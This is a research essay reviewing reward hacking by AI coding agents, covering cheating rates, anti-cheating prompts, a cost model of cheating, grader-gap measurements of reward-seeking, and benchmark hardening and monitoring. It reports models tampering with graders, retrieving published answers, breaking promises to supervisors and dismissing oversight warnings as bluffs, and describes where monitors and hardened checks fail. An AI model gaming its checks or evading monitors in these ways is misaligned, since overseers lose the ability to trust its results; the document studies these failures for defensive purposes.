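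Telling newer models not to cheat reduces cheating much more in some than in others. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems. The instruction lowered the rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview, but only from 45.0% to 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Prasad and colleagues tested instructions on a larger scale in *BAITBENCH*, published in August 2026. Overall, the two AI judges recorded cheating in 57.1% of their judgements. In half the runs, the prompt told agents not to rely on leaked data, duplicates or other shortcuts, and to discard any result that relied on them. This lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, possibly by chance.

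The prompt's warning had more effect on what agents wrote about their shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues compared runs in which an agent cheated on the same task both with and without the warning. The agent openly questioned whether its method was valid in 9.7% of the runs without the warning and 26.5% of those with it, but it still submitted the solution.

Some of these cases may not have been deliberate. The judges could count a solution as reward hacking if it did much worse on the held-out data, even when its code contained no obvious exploit. A standard method that predicts each row from the most similar ones would benefit from near-duplicates without the agent noticing them. Agents identified the shortcut or questioned their method in 59.3% of the runs that both judges counted as cheating. A warning can't deter an agent that doesn't realise it is taking a shortcut, so the warning's small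 average effect doesn't prove that agents ignore instructions they understand.

### What a larger dataset changes

*BAITBENCH* agents cheated less when they had more data. This may be because honest work became easier, but the larger table also made some of the exploits harder, as the design of the three tasks shows.

- In the first task, each row carried the identifier of a person or device. With 100 rows there were only 20 of these, far too few to work out how 50 columns affect the answer. A larger table made honest prediction possible, while the exploit stayed the same: average the four training rows with the same identifier.
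- In the second task, the agent had to find near-duplicates without an identifier. A simple search compares 1,600 pairs of rows in the smallest table and 1.6 billion in the largest.
- In the third task, the answers were coin flips. The best of 100 random guesses would get nearly 80% of 20 test answers right, but only about 51% of 20,000.

A larger table therefore lowered *L* in the first two tasks and raised *X* in the second. In the third task, it made it almost useless to cheat by trying many models until one did well by chance.

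The first task is the clearest test of whether making honest work easier is enough to reduce cheating, because only honest work became easier. It was also the one task where cheating didn't fall, which counts against the idea. More data can't make honest work as accurate as the exploit in this task, because the 50 columns account for at most 40% of the variation in the answers, while averaging the four matching rows accounts for about 75%.

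### Training as a deterrent

Defenders of the cost account can reply that the choice rule already includes training, as part of the deterrent *D*. On this reading, V3 and R1-Zero faced similar values of *L* and *X*, but R1-Zero's training left it with a much smaller *D*. The reply also explains why models that rarely cheat still cheat more often on Thaman's hard tasks, which wouldn't happen if training simply turned cheating on or off. As *L* rises, the saving from cheating exceeds even a large *D* more often.

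Thaman's results allow a rough test of this. If every model has one fixed deterrent and all face the same tasks, the models should rank in the same order by cheating rate on standard and hard tasks. Apart from ties, the only models that change places are DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates on standard tasks were 0.2 points apart. But the ranking would also stay the same if some models were more inclined to cheat for reasons unrelated to effort.

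Predicting the size of the increase is a harder test. Suppose the saving from cheating, *L* − *X*, varies between tasks, with many small savings and a few large ones. If it follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* calls, the share of tasks on which the saving exceeds the deterrent is

e^(−*D*/*m*).

The median honest run takes 12 calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, and the exploit takes two, so the typical saving *m* roughly doubles, from 10 calls to 21. Doubling *m* changes the share of tasks on which the model cheats to e^(−*D*/2*m*), the square root of the original share. A model that cheats on 4% of standard tasks should therefore cheat on about 20% of hard ones.

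| Model | Standard tasks | Prediction for hard tasks | Prediction if agents notice a quarter of exploits | Actual rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 37.3% | 18.6% | 22.3% |

The simple version predicts about twice as much cheating on hard tasks as Thaman found. If agents notice an exploit in only a quarter of runs, the predictions halve and come close to the actual rates. But Thaman didn't measure how often agents noticed exploits, and the only reason to choose a quarter is that it fits those rates.

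The main objection to treating training as a deterrent is that anyone can choose a value of *D* afterwards that reproduces a given exploit rate. The value also depends on the other assumptions. With an average saving of 10 calls, R1-Zero's exploit rate of 13.9% implies a deterrent of about 20 calls if the model always notices the exploit, and about 6 if it notices a quarter of the time. Neither value explains the rate unless it also predicts a result that wasn't used to choose it.

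A single deterrent value per model may not be enough either. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from web access in Cursor's audit, which suggests a strong deterrent or little skill at finding answers. Yet in *BAITBENCH* it had the highest exploit rate of the seven agents, at 76.1%. It may plausibly treat copying a published repair as cheating but looking up an identifier in its own training data as ordinary statistics. But if the deterrent can take a different value for every exploit, the choice rule can fit any result and therefore predicts nothing.

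### Measuring the deterrent separately

To make the account falsifiable, researchers would have to measure the deterrent on one set of tasks and use it to predict cheating on another. They could tell an agent about an exploit, so that finding it takes no effort, and then lengthen the honest route step by step until the agent cheated half the time. If that happened when cheating saved 15 calls, the deterrent would be equivalent to 15 calls. The account would then have to predict the exploit rate on new tasks with known savings, without adjustment. It also implies that making the exploit three calls longer would have the same effect as making honest work three calls shorter. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of both routes in their games, but not in a common unit that would allow this comparison.

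A different approach is to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, do this by training two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain feature of code, such as a particular way of writing loops, while users or developers prefer the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks and calculate the

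grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the alternative).

A model that ignores the grader has a gap near zero. The two ways of writing a loop take about the same effort, so effort can't explain the gap.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during RL, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap tended to grow as training went on, more strongly in some sets than in others. In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 while the task stayed the same.

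The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the average gap for one coding feature rose from 33 points in the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B to 86 in a version trained to reward hack. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which matched its makers' view that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

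The grader gap isn't the same as the deterrent, *D*, but it can help to separate the two reasons for avoiding cheating that *D* combines. A model may expect the grader to penalise cheating, or training may have made it reluctant to cheat whatever the grader rewards. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that graders reward honesty and mostly broke it otherwise, so little of its restraint came from trained reluctance. For such a model, *D* would change with the model's beliefs about each grader, and a value measured on one task might not apply to the next.

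Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models don't always believe what they read there. In the number task, the late version of o3 sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning, and it often convinced itself that the warning was a bluff. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues taught the belief through training. A weak response to a threat, such as Ozer and Nti's notice of a human audit, may therefore reflect disbelief rather than indifference to being caught.

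Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether the gap predicts how much cheating increases when honest work gets harder. Researchers could measure the gap in several versions of one model, then give those versions tasks with known values of *L* and *X*. If training acts as a deterrent, versions with a larger gap should start cheating at smaller savings whenever they expect the grader to accept the result. If all the versions started cheating at the same savings, or if the size of the saving made no difference, the deterrent account would be wrong for that model.

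## Whether evaluators can keep exploits expensive

Training affects how willing an agent is to cheat. Evaluators can also make exploits harder to find or carry out. Greater skill and wider access make exploits easier, so evaluators have to keep pace with both.

### Hardening one benchmark

Thaman ran the Reward Hacking Benchmark in an ordinary version and a hardened one. The ordinary version followed common practice by leaving grading scripts and information about the answers in folders the agent could read. The hardened version applied four measures, which Thaman also tested one at a time. Together, they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

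| Measure | How it works | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Protected grading | The grader runs outside the agent's environment and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| Reduced file access | The agent can open only the files that the task requires | 4.1% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results or requires evidence that the agent did each step | 4.4% |
| Randomised outputs | File names change, or a unique code has to pass through every step | 5.2% |
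| All four | | 0.8% |

Used alone, the four measures reduced cheating by 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. These reductions add up to 8.5 points, but the cheating rate was only 6.5% to begin with, so some measures must have stopped the same exploits. If each had blocked a fixed share of cheating regardless of the others, the four together would have left about 1.3%. The actual figure was slightly lower, perhaps because agents blocked by one measure sometimes switched to an exploit that another would have stopped.

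Hardening lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 points but the success rate by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. If cheating had been the only way to succeed in those 5.7% of runs, the success rate would have fallen to 77.5%. This suggests that legitimate routes were available all along.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because Thaman's grader recomputes results on hidden data, so it already failed many runs with forged results. Removing an exploit that never earned a pass can't lower the success rate. The result is therefore better evidence that hardening didn't harm honest work than that every cheating agent could have succeeded honestly.

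The ordinary version also contained decoy files, which may have raised its exploit rate, and the hardened version removed them. The same automatic rules identified exploits in both versions, so they could have missed a new kind of exploit that agents adopted in response to the hardening. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

### When a restriction improves the balance

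Some restrictions remove only the exploit, as Thaman's did in the log task. Others also remove legitimate help, as Jain's sealed environment did when it blocked access to documentation as well as published repairs. A restriction may also close an easy exploit but leave one that takes more work.

An invented example shows when each kind changes the agent's choice. Honest work takes 12 calls at first, the exploit takes 2, and the deterrent is equivalent to 4 calls.

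| Restriction | Honest work | Exploit plus deterrent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Cheats |
| Removes the only exploit | 12 | None available | Works honestly |
| Leaves a 10-call exploit | 12 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Works honestly |
| Leaves a 10-call exploit and removes documentation | 18 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Cheats |

Removing only exploits never makes cheating more attractive. A restriction that also removes help for honest work makes cheating less attractive only if it adds more calls to the exploit than to honest work. In the last row, it adds eight calls to the exploit and six to honest work, so the advantage of cheating shrinks from six calls to four. If the restriction had removed every exploit, the agent would have worked honestly, but each task would have taken 50% more calls.

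Leaving an exploit that takes more effort prevents cheating only while honest work is still easier. The agent in the third row would cheat again on tasks that take 15 calls to do honestly. It would also cheat on the original tasks if the remaining exploit were harder to detect and the deterrent fell from 4 to 1, which would lower the exploit's total from 14 to 11.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested both cheating and honest work with three AI agents. One attacked a task's grader, another repaired the weakness, and a third attempted the task honestly to check that it was still possible after the repair. The researchers told the attackers to cheat, so their figures measure how difficult the exploits were, not how often an agent would choose them.

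On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, the repairs cut the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39.2% to 16.7%. They also cut the pass rate of its honest attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the repaired grader rejected honest solutions that took a different approach from the reference solution. The repairs still hindered cheating more than honest work, raising the average number of attempts per success from 2.6 to 6.0 for cheating and from 1.3 to 1.5 for honest work.

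On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, Zhong, Segal and colleagues saved money by checking each repair against one reference solution instead of fresh honest attempts. By the last round, every attack on the task they examined failed, but so did every honest solution, because the repairs had disabled a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution did not use. After the researchers relaxed two restrictions, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed. If a developer had trained a model on the unrelaxed version, the model could have earned reward only through an exploit that the repairs had missed.

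### Defending against a stronger agent

Evaluators have to prepare for models more capable than those available when they do their work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* by having GPT-5.6 Luna repair 102 Terminal Bench tasks and then having the stronger Claude Opus 5 try to cheat on them. They first moved the grader to a separate environment, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair.

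| Claude Opus 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded without sight of the grader | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the agent could read the grader | 99.3% | 63.1% |

The repairs barely lowered the pass rate for honest work, because the researchers tested each one on known good solutions and on a new honest attempt. Without these checks and a review of each repair, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

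The weaker model made cheating much harder for the stronger one, as long as the stronger one couldn't see the grader's code. The stronger model then needed an average of 8.3 attempts per successful attack, compared with 1.6 when it could read the code. Hiding the code may not keep working throughout training, though. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues described earlier, a model learned what its grader would accept without being shown the code.

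Later rounds of repair also brought smaller gains. Among attackers that could read the grader, each of the first two rounds lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and each of the last five lowered it by less than one. Zeng and colleagues used the same model for every round of repair, so a newer model might have found more weaknesses.

Evaluators can't assume that a task is free of exploits because an attacking agent has stopped finding them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that probed training environments until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. In one version of Zhong, Segal and colleagues' KernelBench experiment, an attacking agent that couldn't read the grader had stopped finding exploits by the second round, but Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks on the repaired task, the same rate as before any repairs.

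### Blocking an exploit during training

Rogero notes that some agents have looked for other routes when developers closed one. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba dealt with this in February 2026 while training a coding model on repairs to real software. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team had already removed later versions of each project from the model's environment, but the model learned to retrieve published repairs as it improved.

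The team thought it unreasonable to cut off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. To remove the exploit but keep these legitimate uses, the team instead blocked commands that tried to reach a project's online repository and told the agent they were prohibited.

The report found that the model increasingly learned to retrieve the answers when it was trained without the block. With the block in place, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, kept improving, and average turns per task rose from 50 to 130. The team interprets the longer runs as a new ability to sustain long tasks. Longer runs also meant more effort per honest attempt, and a 130-turn repair takes far more effort than looking up an answer, so the block probably mattered more late in training than at the start.

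The team inspected the agent's runs by hand and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated cheating. But the team gives no exploit rates for the two versions, and people who look for known kinds of cheating may miss new ones.

### Why checking may fall behind

By June 2026 the same team was more pessimistic. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that coding agents can now produce complicated programs faster than anyone can reliably check them, so checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, contrary to the traditional view in computing.

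The team argues that every check is a proxy, because people can't fully state what they want and often notice an omission only when they see a program that gets it wrong. It adds that training rewards a model for passing the check, so a more capable model is also better at exploiting the difference between the check and what people want. The team concludes that no fixed check can remain effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep improving their checks as well.

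On this account, a good check must be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to people's intentions and hard to exploit. Ordinary software tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges are cheap and more faithful but easier to fool. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool but too expensive to use at scale.

The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as intended. But the theorem also applies to programs written by weak agents, so it can't explain why checking would fall further behind as agents improve.

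In the team's first experiment, a model trained on software repairs in an environment the team had already hardened. It passed 60.0% of its training runs overall, 41.5% of those in which it tampered with the grading program, and 72.3% of those in which it retrieved a ready-made solution. Hardening seems to have removed the advantage of tampering but not of retrieval. The comparison is rough, since agents may tamper mainly on tasks where they are already failing.

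The team then added a monitor that read everything the agent did and reduced its reward when it took a suspicious shortcut. They added new shortcuts to the monitor's list as they appeared during training. These are the average results on three sets of software repairs.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
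| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, but honest successes rose by 20 points, equivalent to almost three-quarters of the drop in exploits. The model could evidently learn to do much of this work properly. In the choice rule, the monitor raised the deterrent without making honest work harder. But the same monitor both shaped the training and produced these figures, so a model that had learned shortcuts outside the monitor's list would have appeared honest.

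The second experiment concerned web pages. When AI judges scored only the code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores. The team replaced these judges with one that clicked through each page in a browser and scored what happened. Models trained with this judge did better on test tasks, and their code stayed about the same length. This more faithful check took more work, so to limit that work, the judge planned all its clicks in advance instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result.

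In the third experiment, the team collected about 125,000 conversations between professional programmers and a coding assistant. Users know best what they want, but they seldom say whether they got it. After the opening request, 76.6% of their messages expressed neither approval nor disapproval. Training on the messages that expressed one or the other raised the score on one internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The experiment shows that such feedback is useful but doesn't test whether a model could learn to exploit it.

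The last experiment used an AI agent to judge whole programs written from a description. With an early set of instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four programs for the same task 57.9% of the time. It sometimes read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired a program's faults before scoring it. Better instructions raised its accuracy to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%, so better models can improve checking as well as cheating.

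These experiments support the claim that a fixed check becomes less effective over time. They are weaker evidence that checking must fall behind, because the team's improved checks worked better than the old ones in every comparison. The team didn't measure whether each improvement took more effort than the last.

### The cost of checking and the cost of a tool

Connecting a tool to an agent is mostly a one-off job, but every task the tool affects may need new checks. Wang and Huang expect evaluation budgets to grow more slowly than the number of ways tools can interact.

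*AutoGym* (2026) estimates that creating a task with its environment and grader costs $500 to $1,000 with an expert and $2 to $8 with an automated system. If hardening a task against exploits cost $3 (an invented figure), it would add less than 1% to the cost of an expert-written task but more than double the cost of the cheapest automated ones. Developers who generate tasks in bulk would therefore be more tempted to skip it.

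Suppose connecting a new tool costs $500 and opens an exploit on 1,000 existing tasks (both figures are invented). Hardening the tasks separately at $3 each would cost $3,000, six times as much as connecting the tool. If the tasks share a grader, an agent can reuse the exploit across them, but one repair may also protect them all for a few dollars. Zhong, Segal and colleagues found this kind of saving on KernelBench, where all the final defences of the task they examined came from repairs to 13 other tasks.

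Evaluators have to pay to check every run. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests a method that looks for evidence that an agent completed a task on a computer. The method needs tens of tool and model calls per run, about ten times as many as asking an AI judge once. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure called the verification tax, which divides the combined cost of testing, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the code. If an agent writes a change for $2 and checking it costs $6, the tax is 3. If a better agent writes the same change for $1, the tax doubles to 6 even though checking still costs $6. The tax can therefore rise without exploits getting easier, but a higher tax does mean that checking takes up more of the budget, which may tempt developers to do less of it.

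Evaluators also need to check their own tests, because a test that rejects correct work gives an agent more reason to cheat. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it usually solved, so some tasks that seem hard may have bad tests.

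Improving the grader can't fix every task. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong, Segal and colleagues conclude that an evaluator would have to rebuild the environment to tell the two apart.
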